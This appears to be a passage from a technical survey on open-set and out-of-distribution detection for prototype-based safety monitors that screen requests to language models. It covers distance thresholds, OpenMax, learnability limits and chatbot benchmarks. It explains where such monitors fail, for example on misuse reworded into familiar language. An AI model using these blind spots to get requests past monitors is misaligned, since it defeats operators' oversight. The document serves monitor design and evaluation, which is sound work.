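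## When does a distance threshold let the monitor decline to decide?

A monitor can abstain if its operator sets a maximum distance and the monitor gives no label to any request farther than that from every prototype. Image recognition researchers developed the theory of such limits under the name open-set recognition, which means classification where some inputs belong to classes absent from training. They call abstention "rejection", but rejecting a request in this sense does not block it.

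### Open space risk

The first formal definition of the problem came from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They argue that a classifier has no good basis for labelling inputs far from all its training examples. They call that region open space, and they measure how much of it a classifier labels anyway. For a single class, such as "harmful", the open space risk is

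$$R_{\mathcal O}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier labels $x$ "harmful" and 0 elsewhere. $S_o$ is a large ball containing the harmful examples and the space around them, and $\mathcal O$ is the part of the ball far from those examples. The ratio is the share of the "harmful" region that lies far from any harmful example.

With the two prototypes used above, safe at (0, 0) and harmful at (2, 0), the plain nearest-prototype rule labels everything to the right of $x=1$ harmful. Within a circle of radius 10 around the midpoint, that region has an area of 157. If all the harmful examples sit at (2, 0) and "far" means more than 1 unit away, only 3.14 of that area is near the examples, so the open space risk is 0.98. For a circle of radius 100, the risk is 0.9998, and it approaches 1 as the circle grows because the rule labels an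 unlimited area harmful.

Scheirer and colleagues' first remedy was to add a second boundary parallel to the first. In the example, the monitor could call a request harmful only if $x$ is between 1 and 4. It would then abstain on the lock catalogue at (10, 0), but it would still label the Morse recipe at (1.2, 50) harmful, because the strip between the boundaries is infinitely long.

A classifier can get an open space risk of zero by labelling almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising $R_{\mathcal O}(f)+\lambda R_{\mathcal E}(f)$, where $R_{\mathcal E}$ is the error on the training examples and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts.

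The formula for open space risk measures volume, which can be a poor guide to where requests land. In 1,024 dimensions, a ball with a 10% larger radius has about $10^{42}$ times the volume. A monitor that accepted requests up to 10% beyond the radius of the "near" region would therefore have an open space risk of almost exactly 1, even if no request landed in the extra space. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as only one possible definition.

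### Nearest Non-Outlier

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, added a maximum distance to the nearest-mean rule and called the result Nearest Non-Outlier. Each class gets the score

$$\hat f_c(h)=\frac{1}{V_\tau}\left(1-\frac{\lVert W^\top h-W^\top\mu_c\rVert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the maximum distance and $W$ is a learned matrix that rescales the embedding and may reduce its dimensions. $V_\tau$ is the volume of a ball of radius $\tau$. It is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the decision. The score falls steadily with distance, reaches zero at $\tau$ and is negative beyond it. The rule picks the class with the highest score, or "unknown" if no score is positive.

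With $\tau=5$ and no rescaling, the rule abstains on the Morse recipe, which is 50 units from both prototypes, and on the lock catalogue, which is 8 units from the nearer one. It still mistakenly calls the email question at (1.2, 0) harmful, because that request is only 0.8 units from the harmful prototype and a distance limit doesn't correct mistakes made close to the prototypes.

Bendale and Boult's theorem covers any score made by adding functions that fall towards zero with distance from the known examples, with no negative weights. For any such score, a high enough threshold reduces the open space risk to any chosen level, including zero. This works because each function exceeds its threshold only in a limited region around the examples, and a finite number of limited regions is still limited. However, Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier at the zero-risk threshold may recognise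 few or no new examples of its classes.

A second theorem extends the result to embeddings that have passed through a linear transformation such as $W$. This guarantee is weak if $W$ discards dimensions. If $W$ keeps only the first of the two numbers, the Morse recipe at (1.2, 50) and the email question at (1.2, 0) both become 1.2, and the rule accepts both. The theorem still holds because it covers only a ball of fixed size in the original space, but Bendale and Boult note that the risk there may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions. A language model or sentence encoder also discards information about a text, but non-linearly, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the texts themselves.

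With a distance threshold, MLPM would need more memory than the published estimate, because computing an absolute distance requires the full covariance matrix at each layer.

### Ambiguity is a different reason to abstain

Many classifiers abstain when their top two scores are close, or when their highest probability is low. This is called ambiguity rejection, and it doesn't require a distance threshold. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that such classifiers still assume every input belongs to a known class.

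For example, a monitor with an ambiguity rule might abstain if the highest probability, calculated from squared distances, is below 0.75, while one with a distance rule might abstain if the nearest prototype is more than 5 units away.

| Request | Highest probability | Ambiguity rule | Nearest prototype | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email question (1.2, 0) | 0.69 | abstains | 0.8 | harmful |
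| Lock catalogue (10, 0) | almost 1 | harmful | 8 | abstains |

The ambiguity rule accepts the catalogue because confidence based on squared distances keeps rising as a request moves out along that line, as shown earlier.

Ambiguity between known classes can help identify unfamiliar inputs when those inputs tend to land between the classes. In *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning*, Wang, Liao and Gan (2023) identified wireless devices from their radio signals, using a rule based on the gap between the best and second-best prototype match. The rule rejected about 95% of signals from eight unknown devices and correctly recognised 84% of signals from ten known ones. However, they had trained the network to form compact groups around its prototypes, and a ready-made encoder has not been trained this way on a monitor's policy classes.

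### Rules that use both

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduces OpenMax, which adds a distance check to an ordinary neural classifier. OpenMax uses the list of scores, one per class, that the network produces just before the softmax. For each class, it averages these lists over the training examples of that class that the network classified correctly, and the average becomes the class's prototype. It then measures how far those examples lie from the prototype and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiments).

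The fitted curve turns a new input's distance into a number $F_c$ between 0 and 1, which rises as the distance becomes extreme for class $c$. OpenMax moves that fraction of the class's score $v_c$ to a new "unknown" class:

$$\hat v_c = v_c\,(1-F_c), \qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_c v_c F_c .$$

This version leaves out a weighting that makes the correction smaller for lower-ranked classes. (The formula printed in the paper would shrink the scores of nearby inputs and spare distant ones, the reverse of what its text describes.)

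Suppose a request scores 8 for harmful and 3 for safe. An ordinary softmax gives harmful a probability of 0.99. If the request is at a normal distance for harmful examples ($F=0.05$) and an extreme one for safe examples ($F=1$), the scores become 7.6 for harmful, 0 for safe and 3.4 for unknown, and harmful still has a probability of 0.98. If the distance is extreme for both classes, unknown gets the total score of 11 and a probability above 0.999.

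Bendale and Boult prove that the OpenMax rule limits open space risk, measured in the space of class scores. They also keep a check for ambiguity, because some images of unknown objects produce weak scores without being far from a prototype. OpenMax therefore abstains if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, combine the two signals by multiplying them. Let $d_c$ be the unsquared distance to the centre of class $c$. The softmin is the softmax of the distances with a minus sign, as in the earlier probability formula, and the rejection score is

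$$\gamma_c=d_c\left(1-\frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}\right).$$

The monitor picks the class with the lowest $\gamma_c$, and abstains if even that score exceeds a threshold.

The rejection score multiplies an input's distance from a prototype by one minus its softmin share, so the score can be low when only one of those factors is small. Miller and colleagues write instead that a low score requires both a small distance and a high softmin share. The lock catalogue is 8 units from the harmful prototype and has a softmin share of 0.88, so its score is 8 × 0.12, or about 0.95. A request at (1, 3) is only 3.2 units from each prototype, but its score is 1.58 because it is equally close to both. With a threshold of 1, the rule would label the catalogue and abstain on the nearer request.

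The score grows without limit, so the rule eventually abstains in every direction. With two prototypes a distance $G$ apart and a threshold $\theta$, the farthest request it can accept lies $\theta(1+e^{G})$ from its nearest prototype. For $\theta=1$, that is 8.4 units if the prototypes are 2 apart and 404 units if they are 6 apart. Miller and colleagues' full method also trains the network to pull each class into a tight cluster around a fixed centre, which allows a much lower threshold, but an operator who uses only the formula doesn't get that benefit.

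Two separate checks avoid this trade-off between the factors. In *P-ODN* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2019), the classifier accepts an input if its best score is above the threshold for that class and rejects it if all its scores fall below a lower threshold. It uses the gap between the top two scores only for inputs in between. The scores are based on the reciprocal of squared distance, so they approach zero far from every prototype, and the classifier rejects a distant input even if the gap is large.

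### Setting the limit from known requests

All these rules need a threshold, and the operator usually has no examples of the requests it is meant to catch. One solution is to set the threshold from the distances of known requests, for example at the distance that 95% of known harmful requests fall within. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) uses the same percentage for every class of plankton but calculates a separate threshold for each, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

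Separate distance limits for each class suit a monitor whose safe examples are more varied than its harmful ones. If both classes shared a limit wide enough for the safe class, the monitor could label a request harmful even when it was far from the harmful examples. Nearest Non-Outlier could use one limit for all classes because its learned matrix puts their distances on a common scale.

The quantile gives a precise guarantee about known requests. Suppose the operator holds back 99 known requests of a class, measures their distances to the prototype and uses the 95th smallest as the limit. A new request of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are beyond the limit, so the monitor will abstain on it with a probability of 5%. With $n$ held-back requests and the $k$-th smallest distance as the limit, the probability is

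$$1-\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

A small policy set limits how low the rate can be set. With 50 held-back requests, setting the threshold at the largest distance still gives a rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%. A 1% rate needs at least 99 held-back requests.

The guarantee also requires new requests to come from the same mix as the held-back ones. If users start writing longer prompts, the monitor may abstain on far more than 5% of them, even if the users' aims are familiar.

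The calculation guarantees nothing for unknown requests. The same threshold might catch all the requests for one new scam and none for another, depending on where the encoder places them, and the known distances contain no information about that. Bendale and Boult acknowledge in the OpenMax paper that experiments cannot find the best threshold over all unknown classes.

Operators can use known categories as stand-ins for unfamiliar requests. Nearest Non-Outlier sets its distance threshold by treating some training categories as unknown and choosing the distance that best separates them from the rest. The operator of a safety monitor could likewise remove every malware example, rebuild the prototypes and count how many malware requests the monitor declines to decide on. The count would help estimate how the monitor handles new misuse that differs from the policy set about as much as malware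 differs from fraud.

### Distances in 1,024 dimensions

When embeddings have many dimensions, almost no members of a class are close to its mean, which a two-number example doesn't show. Suppose the embeddings of one class have 1,024 numbers, each varying independently around its mean in a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a request in that class to the class mean is then a sum of 1,024 terms that average 1 each. It is about 1,024, give or take 45, so the distance is about 32, give or take 0.7. The 99th percentile is about 33.6, so a limit set there would reject 1% of the class's members.

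A request 10 units from the mean would pass a maximum-distance threshold, although it is about 31 standard deviations closer than a typical member, because the threshold only catches requests that are too far away. This could matter for monitors, since Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often have short embeddings, which would put them near the mean of any class centred close to the origin. Adding a minimum distance at the 1st percentile, about 30.4, would catch requests that are unusually close, but would also set aside another 1% of known ones.

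A more serious problem is that a large shift in one direction barely changes the total distance. Suppose requests for a new scam vary as much as the known ones, but their average is shifted by 8 units in a single direction. That is 8 standard deviations, which would be easy to detect if the operator knew which direction to check. But their squared distance averages only 1,024 + 64 = 1,088, a distance of about 33, so roughly four in five would fall within the 33.6 limit. With a shift of 15 units, only about 2% would.

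The operator should also set the limit with examples that were not used to compute the mean, because an average lies closer to the examples that went into it than to new ones. With 100 examples, this effect turns an intended 1% rejection rate into about 3%. Estimating the covariance matrix from the same examples widens the gap.

These figures assume a Gaussian distribution, which real embeddings follow only roughly. Setting the threshold with held-out requests gives the correct limit for known requests under any distribution, but variation in the other 1,023 directions can still mask a change in one.

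### Can any method learn to detect the unknown?

There are mathematical limits on what any rule, however well designed, can learn from known examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out these limits in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means scoring how unlike the training data an input is, to set unusual inputs aside.

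Their definition starts with a collection of possible situations. Each situation $D$ consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs and the share of inputs that are unknown. A learning method $A$ receives $n$ known examples, $S$, and produces a detector. If $R_D(h)$ is the expected error of detector $h$, OOD detection is learnable when some method satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h} R_D(h)\right]\le \epsilon(n)\quad\text{for every } D,$$

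with $\epsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. The second term in the brackets is the lowest error that any available detector could reach. The method must therefore approach the best possible result in every situation in the collection, at a rate that holds for all of them.

If the collection includes every situation, learning the best detector from known examples is impossible for any family of detectors that offers a real choice, because known and unknown requests can overlap. Suppose one region of embedding space contains 20% of known requests and 50% of unknown ones, for example because requests for fake café reviews land among ordinary café questions. Known and unknown requests are easy to separate elsewhere. If 10% of all requests are unknown, accepting the region causes errors on 5% of requests and setting it aside causes errors on 18%, so the detector should accept it. If half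 of all requests are unknown, accepting it causes errors on 25% and setting it aside causes errors on 10%, so the detector should set it aside. The known examples look the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which choice is right.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, common kinds of neural-network detector can learn OOD detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A language model accepts a finite number of texts, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 tokens. If an unknown request could be any text outside the known ones, however similar to them, a detector could safely accept only texts it had already seen.

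Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They showed that OOD detection without overlap remains unlearnable even when the detectors are unrestricted and the number of examples needed can vary from one situation to another. In a simple case behind their proof, the correct detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and no one can tell from a finite sample which number is missing. They also showed that when a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unknown, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all such situations. If one request in ten is unknown, that bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error from accepting everything.

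The results become positive if the operator knows that every unknown request is more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible known request. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a stored example without ever accepting an unknown request, and it will accept a growing share of known requests as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that a single sample size is enough for all situations if the known requests also lie within a region of limited size. They prove similar results for cases where the density of known or unknown inputs changes smoothly enough.

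This guarantee applies to distances from individual examples, as in a version of kNNGuard with a maximum distance. It doesn't apply to the distance from an average, because there may be no known requests near the average. The guarantee can also require a huge number of stored examples. In the Gaussian case above, two members of the same class are typically about 45 units apart, so with $\tau=40$ and 100 stored examples, the detector would set aside nearly every new known request.

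The operator of a safety monitor has no such $\tau$. Users can ask for anything, and people who want to evade the monitor can reword a forbidden request until it resembles an allowed one. Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when it is feasible to detect unknown inputs that closely resemble known ones.

These theorems are about guarantees that hold for every situation in a collection, including the worst, so a monitor may still do well on the unfamiliar requests it receives. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual test sets have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between known and unknown inputs. An operator has to measure whether a particular encoder's embeddings show such a gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests.

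## How well do distance scores detect unfamiliar requests in tests?

Researchers have to test whether an encoder places unfamiliar requests far from familiar ones, one encoder and one dataset at a time, because no theorem can settle the question. Most of the tests come from image recognition and from chatbots that sort customers' questions. They measure only whether a score separates new inputs from familiar ones, not whether the new inputs are harmful, so flagging a harmless recipe written in Morse code would count as a success.

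### How a novelty test works

The tester starts with a labelled collection, such as questions to a bank sorted into 77 categories, and splits these into known and held-out classes. The detector gets examples of only the known classes, for training or for computing prototypes. During the test, it gives every input a novelty score, such as the distance to the nearest prototype. Testers can also take the novel inputs from a different collection instead of holding out classes.

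AUROC is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random known one. The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs it also accepts. A "positive" here is a known input, not a harmful one. Some researchers reverse the roles: they set the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector mistakenly flags as novel.

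The two versions of FPR95 can differ a lot. Suppose the distances of known and novel requests both follow bell curves, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 for known requests, and a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2 for novel ones. The AUROC is then 0.91. A threshold that accepts 95% of known requests also accepts 25% of novel ones, while a threshold that catches 95% of novel requests also sets aside 61% of known ones. Operators usually have only known requests to set a threshold with, so the first version is closer to their situation. The FPR95 figures below for text use that version unless stated otherwise.

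A test is also much less informative if the detector trains on the novel classes. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, trained an image encoder with examples from half of the "unknown" classes, stored an average of those examples, and rejected images close to it. With six kinds of animal as known classes and four kinds of vehicle as unknown ones, the AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.781 for the best method without such examples. An operator who already has examples of a new scam can expect some of that benefit, but the higher figure doesn't show how well a detector would catch scams that nobody has collected.

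### Near and far novelty

Suppose a banking chatbot is designed to handle requests about balances and transfers. A request to dispute a charge is near novelty, a new intent in the same domain, while a request for a poem is far novelty because it comes from another domain.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline, treating an input as more novel when its top class has a lower probability. In one of the earliest tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. The baseline detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but words from weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61. They attributed the lower score to weblogs being closer in style to newspaper writing.

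OpenOOD, a standard image benchmark, sorts its novel inputs into near and far groups. *MahaVar* (2026) reports results for two near and three far collections, following this division. Mahalanobis distance averages an AUROC of 0.79 and an FPR95 of 67% on the near collections, and 0.93 and 36% on the far ones. The maximum softmax probability has AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.86. On average, switching to Mahalanobis distance raises AUROC by about 0.06, while moving from near to far inputs raises it by about 0.13.

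The ranking of methods is less stable than this gap. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares 20 scoring methods in 48 settings and finds the statistically leading group in each, first with a measure averaged over all thresholds and then with AUROC and FPR95 together. The top method under the averaged measure was also in the leading group under AUROC and FPR95 in 75% of settings, but in only 56% of those with near novelty. The top method in a published table may therefore not be the best one for the kind of novelty an operator faces or the measure they use.

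### Out-of-scope requests to chatbots

Of the problems researchers have tested at length, out-of-scope intent detection is the closest to the one a monitor faces. An intent is the action a user wants from a chatbot, such as transferring money, and a request is out of scope if it matches none of the intents the chatbot supports.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues at the company Clinc built the standard dataset, CLINC150, and described it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It has 150 intents in 10 domains, from banking to cooking, with 150 requests for each intent. Another 1,200 requests are out of scope, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Some are crowd workers' failed attempts to write a request for one of the 150 intents. Others are responses to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere.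 Only about 69% of the responses workers wrote to these prompts were actually out of scope. The final out-of-scope requests resemble the in-scope ones in style and often in topic, so many of them are near novelty.

The detectors that Larson and colleagues tested in 2019 did badly. BERT, then a leading text encoder, identified the right intent for 96.2% of in-scope requests, but with a threshold on its confidence it caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. The best system caught 66%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples.

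Two years later, the scores were much higher. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by training it further on the in-scope requests. The maximum softmax probability then had an AUROC of 0.971 and an FPR95 of 12.5%, while Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent had an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR95 of 7.3%.

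Some of the remaining errors were wrong labels, such as a plain weather request marked as out of scope. The more informative errors were requests that closely resembled a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Confusing these two phone functions is a minor error for a chatbot, but the difference between sending one's own messages and reading someone else's could be what a safety monitor most needs to detect.

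Recent researchers make the task harder by also holding out some of the intents. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small sentence encoder described earlier, without training it. They split each known intent's examples into two clusters and gave each cluster a mean and a radius,

$$r = m + \lambda s,$$

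where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the examples' distances from the cluster mean, and $\lambda$ sets how generous the boundary is. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance that allows for the variance of each number but not for correlations. The detector rejects a request if it lies outside every radius.

The table gives F1 for out-of-scope requests when three-quarters of the intents are known. StackOverflow is a set of programming questions, and Banking77 is the set of bank questions with 77 intents.

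| Method | CLINC150 | StackOverflow | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| OpenMax | 75.2 | 49.7 | 53.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, trained encoder | 82.1 | 7.2 | 51.4 |
| One learned boundary per intent | 84.9 | 74.1 | 67.3 |
| The same, with distance-aware training | 86.0 | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| Two clusters per intent, untrained MiniLM | 87.1 | 75.6 | 86.5 |

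The nearest-neighbour method comes close to the best on CLINC150 but fails almost completely on StackOverflow, where its F1 is 7.2. If a quarter of the test requests are novel, rejecting every request would give an F1 of 40. With only a quarter of the intents known, rejecting everything would give about 86, so results in that setting look better than they are. The two learned-boundary methods scored 85.1 and 86.6 there on Banking77.

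Despite its lead, Xu and colleagues' system did worse on known intents. On CLINC150 with three-quarters of the intents known, its average F1 on those intents was 66.3, compared with 88.4 for the better learned-boundary method. They blame the later stages, which sort the accepted requests into intents, but the radius may also contribute. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for CLINC150, and if the distances in a cluster follow a bell curve, about 31% of the cluster's own examples lie beyond that boundary (though some may fall within another cluster's boundary). They also used some unknown-intent examples to choose $\lambda$, which an operator facing a new kind of request could not do.

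One of their comparisons is relevant to monitors that read a language model's hidden states. When a small language model, SmolLM-135M, replaced the sentence encoder in the novelty detector, F1 with half the intents known fell from 92.0 to 78.7 on CLINC150 and from 89.7 to 55.7 on StackOverflow. Developers train sentence encoders to put similar texts close together, but they train language models to predict text, so distances between a language model's hidden states may reflect meaning less well. SmolLM-135M is much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter models that MLPM reads, so the result may not apply to them.

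### Small policy sets

These detectors learned from many examples, but a monitor may have only a hundred. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested how well Mahalanobis distance works with few examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of twelve intents. When they computed the covariance matrix from those 60 examples, the AUROC for out-of-scope requests was 0.850. When they kept the same encoder but computed the matrix from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 0.989. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples.

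So the embeddings separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, but the distance scores didn't reflect that separation. A covariance matrix from $n$ examples can record variation in at most $n-1$ directions. RoBERTa's embeddings have 768 numbers, so 60 examples leave at least 709 directions with no recorded variation. The matrix then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions no weight. A new kind of request that differs from the stored ones only in those directions therefore gets a distance of zero.

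A standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that assumes equal variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Shrinkage gives every direction some variance, so a deviation in any direction affects the distance. When Talur and colleagues merged the twelve intents into three, with five examples each, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. The maximum softmax probability, a simple baseline, reached 0.930, much better than the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance. On CLINC150, which had 750 examples at five per intent, shrinkage hardly changed the AUROC (0.943 and 0.948).

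A monitor with 100 stored prompts and 4,096 numbers per hidden state has far fewer examples relative to the size of its hidden state than any of these chatbots. Its operator needs shrinkage or a similar method before a distance limit can be of much use for detecting unfamiliar requests.

### What fine-tuning does to the score

Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder on the known intents greatly helped. For far novelty, the opposite can be true.

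Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. In the far test, the known texts were posts from 20 newsgroups, and the novel ones came from other collections, such as film reviews and image captions. Without fine-tuning, the distance to the nearest stored texts separated the two groups almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.988 and 1.000. The near test split a collection of news items by topic and held some topics out. Without fine-tuning, the AUROC was only 0.816 with nearest neighbours and 0.550, hardly better than guessing, with Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.925 and 0.877.

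*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal in images from narrow fields such as medicine and agriculture. The table shows FPR95 from both experiments. The figures for text use nearest neighbours, and the far test uses RTE, a set of sentence pairs about logical inference.

| Experiment | Encoder | Another domain | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
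| Uppaal and colleagues, text | pretrained only | 0% | 84.5% |
| Uppaal and colleagues, text | fine-tuned | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, images | pretrained only | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, images | fine-tuned | 38.9% | 61.8% |

The geometry of the embeddings explains much of this. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa puts all the newsgroup posts in one tight clump, well away from film reviews. The mean embeddings of the 20 newsgroups are only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from its own group's mean. A post on a new subject would land in the same clump. After one round of fine-tuning, the means are 91 degrees apart, so a post on a new subject can land between them. But the fine-tuned network also treats film reviews as if they belonged to one of its 20 groups, and places them between the groups most like them.

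Yang and colleagues use a proof to explain why the network loses information about domains. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to choose between diagnoses, so a network that keeps only the information it needs for diagnosis discards it. The proof assumes complete compression, which real training does not reach, but the effect can still be large. Networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like medical scans.

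The two text results are compatible because fine-tuning affects the detection of near and far novelty differently. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests resemble the in-scope ones, so Podolskiy and colleagues were mostly testing near novelty, where fine-tuning helps. Uppaal and colleagues also found that stopping fine-tuning early limits the damage to far-novelty detection. In one far test, the AUROC was 0.955 after one round and 0.919 after ten.

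Yang and colleagues prefer two encoders. The first, which is not fine-tuned, rejects inputs from other domains, using the distance to the 50th-nearest training example and a threshold that 99% of training examples pass. The second, which is fine-tuned, looks for new classes among the remaining inputs. They report that this fixes the failure on other domains. Detecting near novelty still depends on the second encoder, and the best near figure in the table is 46.5%. *ReMaD* (2026) adapts the distance instead of the encoder, so that large pretrained models can handle fields their pretraining barely covered without further training or tuning.

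### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is mistaken because it doesn't measure whether an input belongs to a class absent from training, which is what an operator wants to know. A distance score measures whether the input's features are far from the training features, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is uncertain between its known classes. Either score can therefore give the wrong answer about whether an input is new, even when it works as designed.

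Li and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. This training doesn't require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and it represents pictures of the two almost identically. Mahalanobis distance detects the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. To see how common such overlap is, they took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fitted a classifier using both known and novel examples. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two on the harder collections.

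Distance scores can also miss novel images whose features do differ from the known ones, because the difference usually lies in a few directions and distance adds up deviations in all of them, as in the 1,024-dimension example earlier. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But they needed the novel images to find those directions, and the best directions for one novel collection made detection worse on others. With one ImageNet network, detection also improved steadily as they moved from the estimated covariance matrix, which fits the known data more closely, toward one that treats all directions alike. Podolskiy and colleagues had found the reverse for fine-tuned RoBERTa, where Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin. The best distance seems to depend on both the encoder and the type of novelty.

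Confidence scores also fail in some tests. Photographs with several objects lower a classifier's confidence even though they are familiar, and the scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of stripes, a novel class, got the same confidence as ordinary photographs. In a language test, a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar more than 92% of the inputs from two other datasets at the FPR95 threshold. The result for one of these datasets, SNLI, is weak evidence of failure, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels and a good classifier should arguably accept its inputs.

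Li and colleagues also tested the popular remedies. Combining distance and confidence gave no consistent gain. They also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "anything else" class. It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice (presumably computer mice), which are more like porcupines and keyboards than like cups. An operator who tries to cover new misuse with a sample of odd requests may have the same problem.

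The criticism may apply most strongly to networks that learned only from the known classes. The encoders behind prototype-based monitors are trained more broadly, which may lead them to learn many distinctions that the policy set doesn't need. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps, but they found that even the largest image model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than five points of AUROC error from overlapping features in a near-novelty test. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because their oracle was a linear classifier. A distance rule can detect some patterns that a linear classifier cannot, such as novel inputs forming a ring around the known ones.

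Another reply is that a distance score can be useful without measuring novelty itself, as long as novelty and distance usually go together. The near-perfect results of Uppaal and colleagues clearly show that they do for far novelty. The objection largely holds for near novelty. The untouched encoder's 0.550 on new topics repeats the dog-and-cat result in text, with a broadly pretrained model.

Li and colleagues also point out that people often want a classifier to cope with unusual inputs instead of flagging them. An ideal monitor would apply the stored rule to a request about breaking into an email account even if the user worded it in terms of gulls and letterboxes, but would abstain if no rule covered the user's aim. A single distance score can't distinguish new wording from a new aim.

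### From chatbots to safety monitors

A safety monitor typically has two classes, allowed and forbidden, while CLINC150 has 150. Having so few classes does not in itself make unfamiliar requests harder to detect. Talur and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added known intents, because the intents filled more of the space. Going from 3 known intents to 20 reduced the distance from an out-of-scope request to its nearest class average by 20%. With three merged classes and plenty of examples, Podolskiy and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.998.

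The breadth of the classes is a bigger difference. Those three classes came from twelve narrow intents, and the novel requests were mostly opinions, vague remarks and emotional outbursts. A monitor's allowed class has to cover recipes, homework, travel and everything else people may ask. Xu and colleagues thought one average was too crude even for a single intent, such as a balance enquiry, because people word it in different ways. To set a usable distance limit, an operator will probably need many prototypes for the allowed class.

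The word "intent" also has a different meaning in the two settings. In CLINC150 it means the function that the user wants from the chatbot, which is nearly always clear from the wording. A safety policy concerns the purpose behind a request, and a request for fake reviews such as "Write forty cheerful reviews of my café, each from a different customer" uses the vocabulary of honest marketing. Such a request is closer to familiar ones than most of the near-novelty examples in the benchmarks. MLPM, Latent Guard and kNNGuard all use their language models without fine-tuning them on the policy set, so the evidence suggests that adding a distance limit would work well for a new kind of text, such as an agent's log, and poorly for a new aim in familiar language.

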